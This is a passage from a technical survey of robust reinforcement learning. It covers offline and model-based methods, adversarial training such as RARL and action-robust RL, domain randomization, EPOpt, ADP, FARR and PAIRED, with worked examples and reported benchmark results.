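The λ in the last row appears because HyTQ replaces the radius with a penalty. The adversary may choose kernels at any distance, but λ times the total variation distance is added to the learner's objective, which the adversary tries to minimize. With a fail-state, we can solve this problem by hand. Moving probability from a next state s′ to the fail-state lowers the expected value by V(s′) per unit and raises the penalty by λ per unit, so the adversary moves all of it if V(s′) exceeds λ and none otherwise. The update therefore replaces V(s′) with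 the smaller of V(s′) and λ.

For total variation, Panaganti and colleagues equate λ with 1/rho. The bounds then match in size, but the two objectives protect against different things. Suppose the next state has value 4 with probability 0.9 and is a failure with value 0 otherwise. At rho = 0.2, the worst expectation is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. At λ = 5, the adversary leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the expectation stays at 3.6. The penalty does not protect values below λ. Panaganti and colleagues also note that HyTQ could use a radius instead, with a similar guarantee, which would be safer for most users.

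The log may not reduce the number of samples a learner needs. *Hybrid RL* (2022), which introduced the non-robust method that HyTQ extends, cites a result by Xie and coauthors that offline data bring no statistical improvement in tabular problems. The paper instead claims a computational benefit. With a suitable log, a learner can use ordinary regression in place of an optimistic search through all plausible value functions. HyTQ inherits this advantage.

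The new interaction also takes place in the nominal environment, so the robot cannot observe a slip that never happens there. HyTQ rules out this problem by assuming a fail-state. For other divergences, Panaganti and colleagues report that their analysis would need samples from the worst kernel or would give bounds that grow exponentially with the horizon. The purely offline method in the same paper handles KL and chi-square, but its log must cover every policy under every kernel in a large set, which combines the requirements of RFQI and P2MPO.

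### Simulators learned from the log

A log can also be used to train a model that predicts the next state, and the model can then serve as a simulator. RAMBO (Rigter and coauthors, 2022) also makes the model an adversary. According to *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), RAMBO starts short simulated runs from recorded states and trains the policy on them. Meanwhile, it adjusts the model to make the policy do worse, but requires the model to still fit the data.

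A learned simulator gives the learner every kind of access that a log does not provide. The learner can start from any state, draw many next states from the same point and change the dynamics. It can also combine pieces of different recorded episodes into new runs. Starting from recorded states and stopping early keeps these runs near the data, where the simulator's predictions are most reliable.

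However, all this access is to the model, and ten thousand simulated recoveries contain no more evidence about kneeling and lunging than the log did. If the log has no slips, the model can only extrapolate what follows one. The data constraint doesn't limit the adversary there, so the adversary can make both actions look hopeless. The policy then learns to avoid slippery floors, which is useful if there is another route, but it doesn't learn how to get up.

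Where the log is rich, the constraint instead keeps the model close to the nominal kernel. If it allows only models that the data cannot rule out, the adversary supplies the first layer of pessimism, against estimation error, but almost none of the second, against changes in the environment. To protect against a change in friction, for example, the user has to loosen the constraint further, and choosing how far is the same problem as choosing rho.

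Later methods replace the single adversarial model with richer ones. Chen and colleagues' comparison includes ROMB (2025), which optimises against the adverse predictions of several models, and FWM, which generates whole future trajectories instead of one step at a time. Generative methods such as FWM did best among the offline methods when the dynamics changed. Most offline robust methods performed similarly to the algorithms they were built on, and the researchers suggest that the fixed datasets' limited coverage may partly explain this.

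### Robust imitation from a single dataset

The methods described so far learn one task and build robustness into its training. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) adds robustness after training. It starts with a behaviour foundation model, a network pretrained on an exploratory log without rewards, which contains a family of policies indexed by a vector z. To learn a task, the program searches for the z whose policy best imitates a few expert demonstrations. This takes seconds to minutes and leaves the network unchanged.

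The robust version searches for the z that does best under the worst change in how often the expert would visit each state. If every transition distribution changes by at most rho in total variation, these frequencies change by at most γ rho/(1 − γ). Suppose z gives an imitation error of 0.1 in 90% of the demonstrated states and 1 in the rest. The ordinary average is 0.19. If up to 0.2 of the visits can shift, the worst shift moves them all to the badly imitated states and raises the average to 0.37, so the search favours a z without such high errors.

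With γ = 0.99, the limit on the shift reaches 1 at a radius of about 0.01, and at larger radii it excludes nothing. A user who wants protection against larger changes therefore has to tune the permitted shift. A second, slower variant is less conservative because it allows only frequencies that the expert could produce under some kernel.

Agrawal and colleagues report large gains over the standard model on three simulated bodies under changed dynamics, using a small fraction of the computing time of earlier robust imitation methods. Their method needs pretraining data only from the nominal environment, whereas previous attempts to make such models cope with new dynamics needed data from many environments. Anyone who already has a pretrained model can therefore make it robust on a new task without another round of robust training.

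It still needs demonstrations with good coverage. The adversary can upweight only states in the demonstrations, so a recovery the expert never had to perform gets no weight, however large the radius. The objective is also defined over the states the expert would reach, but an imitator that makes a mistake may reach others.

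## Training against an adversary that acts in the environment

An engineer who is allowed to push a robot during training can find out whether it should kneel or lunge after a fall, which can't be learned from a log that contains no slips. In adversarial training, a second learning program does the pushing and searches for the disturbances that most reduce the reward of the program controlling the robot.

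### The game and the access it needs

The two programs play a zero-sum game. At each step, both observe the current state s, and the agent picks an action a while the adversary picks a disturbance w. The next state is drawn from a kernel P(s′ | s, a, w). The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. The agent's goal is the robust objective from the first section, with the worst permitted adversary in place of the worst kernel.

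A fixed adversary behaves like part of the environment, so each one corresponds to a transition kernel. The uncertainty set consists of the kernels that permitted adversaries can produce. The limit on the adversary, such as a maximum force, determines the set's size, as a radius would.

The game requires interactive access and intervention access, which let training reach states that nominal episodes never visit. In the three-step example by Lu and colleagues, the learner had to guess what to do in the bad state. If an adversary can push the process into that state, the learner can practise there. Which states training can reach depends on the kind of intervention.

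| The adversary's move | What the user must control | Next states it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a force | A simulator function for outside forces | Those that a permitted push can cause |
| Change the agent's action | The command sent to the environment | Those that some action can cause |
| Edit the state | The simulator's state | Any valid state within a set distance |

### Forces inside the simulator

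*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, the best-known method of this kind. It treats errors in a simulator as extra forces. Suppose a robot's torso weighs 3.53 kg in the simulator and 10% more in reality. Ignoring rotation, the real torso moves as the simulated one would with an extra force on it. When the torso is at rest, that force is a downward pull of about 3.5 newtons. A policy that can handle any force of that size should also handle the extra weight.

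RARL starts with two random policies and alternates between two phases:

1. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the agent runs episodes against it and improves with TRPO, a standard training algorithm.
2. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary runs episodes and learns to lower the agent's return.

The user sets the maximum force the adversary can apply. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is too high, the adversary can prevent the agent from ever succeeding, and the agent learns nothing useful.

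Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and trained 50 policies per task. The table gives the best policy's average reward without any disturbance.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
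| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2D | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The two methods' best policies differed little, and RARL's was slightly worse on two tasks. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on every task except the pendulum, where the methods were about equal. Much of RARL's benefit without disturbances therefore came from having fewer bad training runs.

The researchers then changed the mass of the pole or torso, leaving out Swimmer because mass hardly affects it. RARL's rewards held up better than the baseline's on the other four tasks, and also when friction was changed on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. On Hopper, the adversary had learned to push against gravity while the foot was on the ground, which reduces friction, so the agent had in effect trained on a slippery floor. But this adversary never applied force to the torso, so the agent's robustness to changes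 in torso mass extended beyond the disturbances it had trained on.

RARL's alternating scheme is still in use. For example, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small aircraft.

### Changing the agent's own action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, point out that methods like RARL require control of a simulator. In their own method, the adversary changes only the agent's action. A short program between the policy and the environment can make this change, so the environment can be a compiled program or even a physical machine.

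The adversary can change the agent's action in two ways. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action b replaces the agent's action a with probability rho. In the noisy version, the environment always receives the mixture (1 − rho)a + rho b.

The probabilistic version has a simple robust update. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward plus γ times the expected robust value of the next state. Then

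V(s) = (1 − rho) × max over a of Q(s, a) + rho × min over b of Q(s, b).

Suppose the best action on a cliff edge is worth 10 and the worst −100. With rho = 0.1, the edge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. A path further inland, where the best action is worth 8 and the worst 6, is worth 7.8, so the agent goes inland. The penalty depends on how much harm a wrong action can do in the current state, unlike the uniform penalty under R-contamination.

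When an adversary replaces the agent's action with probability rho, at most rho of the next-state probability moves, so the resulting transition kernels lie inside the total variation ball of radius rho. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also notes that the set of these kernels is closely related to the ball.

Many disturbances have effects that no action can produce. For a cart balancing a pole, a motor command changes the velocities of the cart and the pole together, in a ratio fixed by the current state. A gust against the pole changes them in a different ratio, so no motor command can imitate it. Wind can also change the path of a hopping robot's centre of mass while the robot is in the air, which its motors cannot do. A heavier body sometimes has partly the same effect as a weaker motor command, which is why Tessler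 and colleagues associate the noisy version with errors in mass.

In the probabilistic version, the agent's maximisation and the adversary's minimisation can be done separately, so some deterministic policy is optimal, whereas in the noisy version the agent may have to randomise. Suppose that, in the noisy version, actions range from −1 to 1, rho is 0.5, and the reward is the absolute value of the executed action. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is 0. If the agent instead picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, its average reward is 0.5 whatever the adversary does.

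Tessler and colleagues prove that an exact algorithm for the probabilistic version converges. The proof does not cover their neural-network implementation, so they call it a heuristic. In their 2019 MuJoCo experiments, both versions beat the underlying algorithm, DDPG, on most tasks, even without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than DDPG on InvertedPendulum, possibly because the adversary was too strong or because they had tuned the settings on a different task, Hopper.

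*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) later found a similar weakness after training 20 policies per method on its own version of the pendulum task. Without disturbances, DDPG had an average cost of 0.6, compared with 4.2 for the probabilistic version and 8.2 for the noisy one.

### Editing the state

In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) use the critic, the network that estimates the value of each state, instead of a second learner. Their method moves the simulator's state a distance rho in the direction in which the estimated value falls fastest, then continues the episode from there. If the critic's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and rho = 0.05, the state moves by (−0.03, −0.04) and its estimated value falls by about 0.25.

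OTP, described earlier, makes similar shifts only in the learning update. This method shifts the simulator's state, so the learner sees what actually happens next. The user must be able to set the simulator's state, know which variables the network's inputs correspond to, and keep the edited state valid.

In one experiment, an agent learned to drive on a simulated motorway while the method changed the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The researchers then tested it in traffic twice as dense. With rho = 0.05, it did at least as well as an agent trained in the dense traffic, and much better than agents trained with RARL or with fictitious self-play, which mixes an adversary's latest strategy with its past ones. The method also did best in a Flappy Bird game when the gaps between obstacles shrank. However, its success depended heavily on rho, which the researchers chose by testing in the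 target environment. A real user might not have access to that environment.

Critic-guided edits harmed an undefended driver more than learned adversaries did when rho was small, but less when it was large. A learned adversary can plan a series of disturbances, while the critic's gradient gives only the best small shift from the current state.

### Overfitting to one opponent

An agent can learn to beat one adversary without becoming robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It may then fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south.

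To check for this, they trained several agents, each against its own adversary, and then swapped the adversaries. Agents did well against the adversary they had trained with and very badly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same powers. Agents trained against three adversaries coped with the swaps.

Their method, RAP, picks one adversary at random from a population for each episode and updates each adversary only on the episodes it played. The adversary adds a disturbance of at most 0.25 to the agent's actions, which range from −1 to 1. The only sources of difference between the adversaries are their random starting networks and the randomness of training. The next table gives rewards, averaged over ten training runs, on held-out tests that changed the friction of individual body parts.

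| Task | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped greatly on Hopper, modestly on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. In another set of Hopper tests, which changed the friction of the whole body and the mass of the torso, training with a single adversary gave slightly lower rewards than training with none. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL may have done better with one adversary because its designers chose carefully where the forces would act.

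On Hopper, robustness declined when the population had more than about three adversaries. The total number of training steps was the same for every population size, so each adversary in a larger population received less training. The researchers did not establish that this caused the decline.

They also point out that a high training reward may only mean that the adversary is weak, so they chose their settings using simulators with altered mass and friction. This step required an adjustable simulator, although training itself required control only of the agent's commands.

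### Unstable training and impossible tasks

Two learners that react to each other may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose the return is x × y, where the agent controls x and the adversary controls y. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium grows by 0.5% per step and doubles in about 140 steps. If they take turns instead, the distance stays bounded, but x and y circle the equilibrium without reaching it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and coauthors that RARL can be unstable even when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, one of the simplest settings in control theory.

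*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by changing how the agent learns. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The agent is the leader, and each of its updates takes into account how the adversary's best response would change. This calculation uses second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of network parameters, so a network with 5,000 parameters has 25 million. The method is guaranteed to converge only to a local solution, and only under smoothness conditions.

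They also change the adversary's goal. A purely hostile adversary has every reason to make the task impossible, which teaches the agent nothing. Theirs maximises

α × (−agent's return) + (1 − α) × best possible return,

where another learner, the oracle, estimates the best possible return under the same disturbance. The last three columns of the next table show the adversary's score for three disturbances.

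| Disturbance | Agent's return | Best possible return | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 8 | 10 | −8 | 1 | 10 |
| Hard but solvable | 3 | 9 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary chooses the impossible task at α = 1, the hard but solvable one at α = 0.5, and the mild one at α = 0.

In a 2022 simulation, the agent had to merge onto a motorway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. A purely hostile adversary learned within about 20 rounds to block the lane, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5 and Stackelberg updates, the agent learned to merge and then move directly to the far lane, and it handled different levels of aggressiveness much better.

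On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the researchers tested delays between a command and its execution. Setting α to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, while 0 gave a fragile policy and 0.6 and 1 gave overly cautious ones. With α fixed at 0.5, the Stackelberg updates also made training steadier than ordinary alternating updates, so some of the improvement came from the updates rather than the new goal. But at any α below 1, the adversary does not seek the agent's lowest return, so the method does not directly optimise the robust value.

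Lee and Lee restrain the adversary differently, by dividing the agent's total cost by the total squared force. Doubling a force quadruples its square, so this helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. On a double pendulum with a constant sideways force of 4, their controller fell in 8% of episodes, while every other method in their main comparison fell in at least 54%. On the easier single pendulum, their method had no clear advantage.

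They also trained a controller against random forces instead of a learned adversary. On the double pendulum, this controller beat RARL at constant forces of up to 2 and in eight of nine combinations of link masses. Training against an unrestrained adversary can therefore produce a less robust controller than training against random forces.

### Estimating the worst action without executing it

More recent work on action robustness keeps the adversary out of the episodes altogether. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train a second critic with the update

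Q(s, a) = r + γ × E [ min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ],

where a′ is the policy's next action and no coordinate of δ may exceed rho in size. The program searches for the worst δ by following the critic's gradient. Meanwhile, the agent executes its own actions in the environment. The policy then improves against a weighted mix of this critic and an ordinary one. When the two critics would push the policy in conflicting directions, the program removes the conflicting part of each push.

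Nie and colleagues prove that the exact form of this procedure converges to the best policy for the worst permitted δ. The practical version, which uses neural networks and an approximate search, has no such guarantee.

They compared it with TD3, the algorithm they built on, and with both versions from Tessler and colleagues, and reported the better of those two in each test. When actions were undisturbed, the average reward on HalfCheetah was 9,745 for TD3, 1,461 for the better earlier version and 12,088 for the new method. On Ant, the figures were 5,548, 705 and 6,228. These results contradict the 2019 finding that training against an action adversary usually improves ordinary performance too. The two studies used different base algorithms and settings, so the effect of adversarial training on ordinary performance seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

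### From beating an adversary to robustness

A policy's robust value is its lowest return against any permitted adversary, so its return against one adversary is only an upper bound on that value. The attacks that Nie and colleagues ran on trained policies show how loose this bound can be. All the attacks in the next table had the same limit on each action.

| Attack on Ant | TD3 | New method |
|---|---|---|
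| None | 5,548 | 6,228 |
| Largest permitted shifts, in random directions | 4,656 | 5,201 |
| Worst action according to an ordinary critic | 3,435 | 4,928 |
| Worst action, allowing for later attacks | 719 | 2,853 |

TD3's return was almost five times as high against the third attack as against the fourth, so testing only the first three would have overstated its robustness. A still stronger attack might lower the figures again. On HalfCheetah, the new method's large advantage over TD3 nearly disappeared under the strongest attack. Its return was 3,228 and TD3's was 2,941, a difference smaller than the reported errors.

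A better test is to freeze the finished policy, train several new adversaries against it from different random starts, and report the lowest return. Pinto and colleagues trained new adversaries against frozen policies, and RARL's policies did better than the baseline's. When the problem is small enough to store in a table, we can solve the adversary's problem exactly and obtain the robust value. With neural networks, the lowest return is only an upper bound on that value, because the new adversaries may also fail to find the worst case.

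Even if the adversary finds the exact worst case, the agent trains only against disturbances that the adversary is allowed to cause. In tests by Lee and Lee, a controller trained with forces of up to 5 fell in 8% of episodes at a force of 4 and in 78% at a force of 6. An adversary that only alters actions cannot reproduce many changes in mass and friction, however high its limit. Raising the limit too far makes the agent cautious about disturbances that will never occur, or prevents it from learning at all.

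The limit on the adversary should therefore come from knowledge of the deployment environment, such as measured wind speeds or the tolerance on a part's weight. Limiting the size of each change may not be enough, since many small changes are implausible in combination. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes training self-driving cars against an adversary that must stay close, in KL divergence, to a reference model. This excludes some implausible attacks, but the protection depends on how well the reference model represents rare, dangerous behaviour. The proof that training converges applies only to an idealised version of the game.

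### Disturbances on real hardware

An action adversary can run on a real robot because it only has to change the commands. At 50 commands per second, a million training steps take about five and a half hours, and with rho = 0.1 the adversary chooses about 100,000 of those commands to make the robot fail. It learns from how much it lowers the agent's return, so it improves by finding the states where the robot is most likely to fall or hit something. In Queeney and Benosman's simulated safety tests, an adversary of this kind caused extra unsafe steps during training.

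An adversary that applies forces to a real robot needs equipment that can push it at the right place and moment, and operators cannot directly overwrite the state of a moving machine. Pinto and colleagues consider real-world training too expensive and dangerous even without an adversary, and they train only in simulation. Reducing the maximum strength of the disturbances would make training on hardware less dangerous, but it would also narrow the range of conditions the robot trains for.

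Nie and colleagues' method avoids deliberate disturbances, but the robot can still fail while exploring. In 2019, Tessler and colleagues tested a similar idea by collecting data without the adversary and applying its effect only in the learning update. The noisy version kept most of its benefit, but the probabilistic version lost its benefit, probably because its update depends on the value of the worst possible action. A competent agent rarely takes that action, so the critic has to estimate its value from little data.

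## Training on many simulators or an adjustable one

An adjustable simulator lets an engineer change a robot's mass, which an adversary that alters the robot's commands cannot do. For example, the engineer can set the torso's mass to 3.5 kg for one episode and 4 kg for the next. The policy then trains directly under the changed dynamics, including in any states that the nominal environment never produces.

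### Collections, ranges and distributions

A learner with a finite collection of separate simulators, perhaps built by different teams, can only choose which one to run. If the simulator is adjustable, each setting of its parameters defines a transition kernel. A distribution over the simulators or settings gives how likely or how important each one is. The engineer has to supply this distribution, and it is not another kind of access.

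A parameter range can be easier to justify than a radius rho. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, give the example of a warehouse whose customers arrive at random at an uncertain average rate. If the simulator assumes one customer an hour and the real rate is two, the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.39. If the rates are instead 100 and 101, the divergence is 0.005. An engineer who knows that the rate may be wrong by one customer an hour can set the range from that alone, but the matching rho also depends on the rate.

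The setting stays fixed for a whole run, so the resulting set of kernels is not rectangular. For a given policy, the learner can still find the worst simulator in a small collection by running enough episodes on each. This soon becomes impossible with an adjustable simulator, since ten values for each of seven parameters give ten million settings.

### Average, worst fraction and worst case

The most common method, domain randomization, draws a simulator or setting at random for each episode and maximises the average return. Training can instead maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of simulators, which is the CVaR from the section on virtual transitions, or the return on the single worst simulator. The choice of objective can change which policy is best. If policy A earns 10, 10 and 1 on three equally likely simulators and policy B earns 6 on each, A has the higher average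 return (7 against 6), but B has the higher return on its worst simulator (6 against 1).

| Objective | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 7 | 6 | A |
| Average over the worst two thirds | 5.5 | 6 | B |
| Average over the worst third | 1 | 6 | B |
| Worst case | 1 | 6 | B |

The choice changes at α = 0.75 and also depends on the distribution. If the engineer gives the third simulator a weight of 1% and splits the rest between the other two, A's average rises to 9.91 and its average over the worst tenth to 9.1. A then scores higher under both objectives, although its worst case is still 1. An engineer can therefore make a fragile policy look good by including many easy settings, unless the objective is the worst case.

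A policy with memory could do better than either, because it can infer which simulator it is in. It might test the dynamics for a few steps, then act like A on the first two simulators and like B on the third. If testing lowers its return by 0.5, it gets 9.5, 9.5 and 5.5. Its average is well above A's, and its worst case is only slightly below B's.

### EPOpt: training on the worst runs

Rajeswaran and coauthors introduced a method for the worst-fraction objective in *EPOpt* (2016). It starts with a source distribution over simulator parameters and repeats the following steps:

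1. It draws a batch of settings and runs the current policy for one episode in each.
2. It ranks the episodes by return and keeps the worst fraction α.
3. It updates the policy using only those episodes.
4. Once the policy is trained, it runs the policy in the target environment, uses the data to update the source distribution, and starts a new round.

The first three steps need only whole episodes, so no simulator has to return to a chosen state. However, at α = 0.1, the learner discards nine of every ten episodes it runs. A small α also made learning unstable when the selection began at the start of training, so it is safer to train on all the episodes first.

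Selecting parameter settings by the return of a single episode can pick out settings where the policy was merely unlucky. Suppose all the simulators are identical, and the policy earns 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Every simulator has an expected return of 9, so the average over the worst tenth of simulators is also 9. But the worst tenth of a large batch of episodes has an average return of about 0. Training on those episodes makes the policy risk-averse towards randomness unrelated to parameter uncertainty. Running several episodes per setting and ranking settings by their average return would reduce this effect but require more simulation.

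The last step needs deployment data. Suppose a robot's foot slips on 60%, 30% or 10% of steps under low, medium or high friction, and the engineer considers the three equally likely. If the real foot slips on three of its first ten steps, Bayes' rule raises the probability of medium friction from 33% to 73%. The engineer can then train the next policy mostly on medium friction. The first policy has to collect these data before the probabilities are updated, which is one reason to make it robust.

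### Taking the worst case at every step

Mankowitz and coauthors, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019), choose the worst simulator separately for each transition. Their target for the value of an action is

r + γ × min over k of Q(s′ₖ, a′ₖ),

where s′ₖ is the next state that simulator k produces from the current state and action, and a′ₖ is the policy's action there. They built this into an algorithm called MPO, but it fits any method that trains a policy together with a value estimate.

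The target requires the next state from every simulator for the same starting state and action. Whole episodes from each simulator don't provide this, because the runs are in different states after a few steps. The user must therefore be able to copy a state from one simulator to another. This is easy when the simulators are versions of one program with different parameters, but it may be impossible when different teams built them.

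This update makes the uncertainty set rectangular, so the set can combine a heavy robot on a climb with a light one in the wind that follows. The set is therefore more pessimistic, since no single simulator contains both.

Randomness in the simulators adds another error. Consider three identical simulators in which the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Each has an expected value of 9, so the worst expected value is also 9. If the program draws one next state from each simulator and takes the lowest value, it gets 10 only when all three draws are worth 10, so its average is 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3. This estimate is too pessimistic, whereas the single-sample robust updates described earlier were too optimistic. The error disappears if the simulators are deterministic or, in this example, if all three use the same random numbers.

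### Choosing which parameters to try

Random sampling can miss a small dangerous region. If 1% of the parameter range causes failures, there is a 37% chance that 100 random settings all miss it. Uniform sampling may also spend time on settings that are too hard for the learner early in training or too easy later. Active methods use the learner's results to choose the next settings.

Xu, Ma and Li (2022), in *Quantification before Selection*, introduced a method called Active Dynamics Preference (ADP). It divides each parameter's range into bins. For each bin, it records the number of visits and the size of the value network's prediction errors. It then draws a batch of candidate settings and trains on those that combine large errors with few visits. A simple bandit algorithm weights the two criteria based on whether the policy's score in a set of validation environments has improved.

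When the researchers varied Hopper's foot mass, ADP at first chose mostly values close to normal. As training progressed, it more often chose light or heavy feet, which make hopping harder, although no one had programmed this order.

In the main tests, the researchers trained each method with parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values and tested it with parameters between 0.2 and 2 times those values. When only one parameter varied, ADP beat uniform randomization on Walker and HalfCheetah and did about as well on Hopper and Ant. RARL, the adversarial method that applies forces, had nearly the worst results throughout. The next table gives average returns over 1,000 random test settings when seven parameters varied at once, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

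| Body | EPOpt | Uniform randomization | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,038 ± 693 | 804 ± 464 | 956 ± 644 |
| Walker | 1,617 ± 812 | 1,738 ± 1,033 | 2,155 ± 1,037 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,167 ± 411 | 3,048 ± 653 | 3,093 ± 649 |
| Ant | 1,307 ± 250 | 1,733 ± 345 | 1,793 ± 299 |

ADP had a higher average than uniform randomization on all four bodies, but always by less than one standard deviation, and on HalfCheetah and Ant by less than 4%. It also had more access, because it learned from the validation environments during training. The test measures average return, so it doesn't show whether EPOpt achieved its own aim of protecting the worst cases. (Xu and colleagues write that EPOpt discards the runs with the lowest returns. It keeps those and discards the others.)

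Bins become less useful as the number of parameters grows. With seven parameters and eight bins each, a joint table has about two million cells, and a learner would rarely visit the same cell twice. The choice of parameters also matters. Altering HalfCheetah's shin mass or foot friction in tests barely changed its return, but randomizing these parameters uniformly during training gave poor policies. Xu and colleagues suspect that the randomization made the value network's training targets unstable.

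### Adversaries and impossible settings

For the worst-case objective, an adversary can choose the parameters before each run. Like the adversaries in the previous section, it has an incentive to make the task impossible.

If the earlier example had a fourth simulator in which every policy earned 0, the worst case would be 0 for both A and B, and the objective would rank them equally. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method, FARR, that excludes such settings. It counts a setting as feasible if some policy can earn at least λ there, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over the feasible settings.

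Another approach is to measure regret, which here means the gap between the best possible return in a setting and the policy's own return. An impossible setting gives every policy the same return, so its regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. The next table assumes that the best possible returns on the four simulators are 10, 10, 6 and 0.

| Objective | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
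| Worst case over all four | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Worst case, feasible at λ = 5 | 1 | 6 | B |
| Worst case, feasible at λ = 7 | 10 | 6 | A |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 5 | 4 | B |

At λ = 7, FARR ignores the third simulator, where A nearly fails, because no policy can earn a return of 7 there. Like a radius, the threshold therefore determines what the policy is protected against. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting λ to the lowest return that an ideal policy would earn in any plausible deployment.

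Regret needs no threshold, but it doesn't measure the worst return. If the best possible return on the first two simulators were 12, the largest regret would be 5 for A and 6 for B. Minimizing the largest regret would then mean choosing A, although A earns only 1 on the third simulator.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which settings are feasible. FARR keeps a population of policies and a population of settings. In each round it trains a new policy against the adversary's current mixture of settings and adds three settings chosen at random. For each new setting it trains a separate evaluator policy, whose return estimates the best possible return. If the evaluator's return is below λ, the adversary receives a large penalty for using the setting. FARR then runs the policies on the settings and solves the resulting matrix game to find the best mixture for each side. Twenty rounds would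 require 80 training runs, 60 of them for evaluators. An evaluator may fail on a setting that is hard but feasible, in which case FARR drops one of the settings where protection matters most.

Lanier and colleagues tested FARR in 2022 on Lava World, a small platform surrounded by lava where the adversary hides a goal from the agent. The agent loses 1 point for each step it takes without reaching the goal, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into lava ends the episode and loses it 15 points. With λ = −10, only goals on the platform are feasible. An unrestricted adversary always hid the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in immediately rather than lose points searching. Domain randomization had the same result because most of the possible goals were in the lava. FARR's agent had the best worst-case return on the feasible goals.

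The regret objective did less well than FARR because its adversary still placed some goals in the lava. When the goal is there, an agent that searches for all 20 steps loses 20 points, while one that jumps in at once loses about 15, so the regret is about 5 even though the task is impossible. Regret removes the adversary's incentive to choose an impossible task only when all policies fail equally badly.

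The researchers also applied random sideways forces to HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, using parameters to describe the distribution of the forces, and tried three thresholds for each body. Agents trained against an unrestricted adversary consistently failed to learn. FARR maintained good performance in the worst feasible case across the thresholds. Domain randomization and regret were competitive only in some cases, such as Hopper with λ = 600. To find out which settings were feasible, the researchers trained seven policies on each of 121 settings, or 847 policies per body. They acknowledge that FARR finds new settings by random search, which may not work with many parameters.

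### Learning to design training levels

PAIRED, which Dennis and coauthors introduced in 2020, trains a teacher to design environments with high regret. Regret depends on the best possible return, which is unknown, so PAIRED estimates regret by training two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, on every environment. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so it learns to design tasks that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If all three reach an equilibrium, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

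*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a teacher that designs mazes has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, and that it often settles too early on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing task, where 12 points define the track, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never recovered. After five million steps, it still couldn't drive a round track. The teacher kept proposing simple tracks because the antagonist could drive them and the protagonist could not.

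Mediratta and colleagues modified PAIRED by rewarding the teacher and both agents for more varied choices and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. Changes like these let PAIRED match or beat methods that search for environments instead of learning to design them. One of those methods, Prioritized Level Replay, generates environments at random and returns to those with the highest estimated regret. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those environments.

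All these methods need only whole episodes at chosen settings. They aim for broad competence across tasks, which does not guarantee performance on a particular set of deployment kernels.

### Mixtures of unknown simulators

Li and colleagues provide such a guarantee for continuous states and a finite number of actions. Their uncertainty set starts from K generating kernels, for example the kernels of K simulators. At every state the adversary picks weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1, and the next state comes from the mixture

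w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_K P_K.

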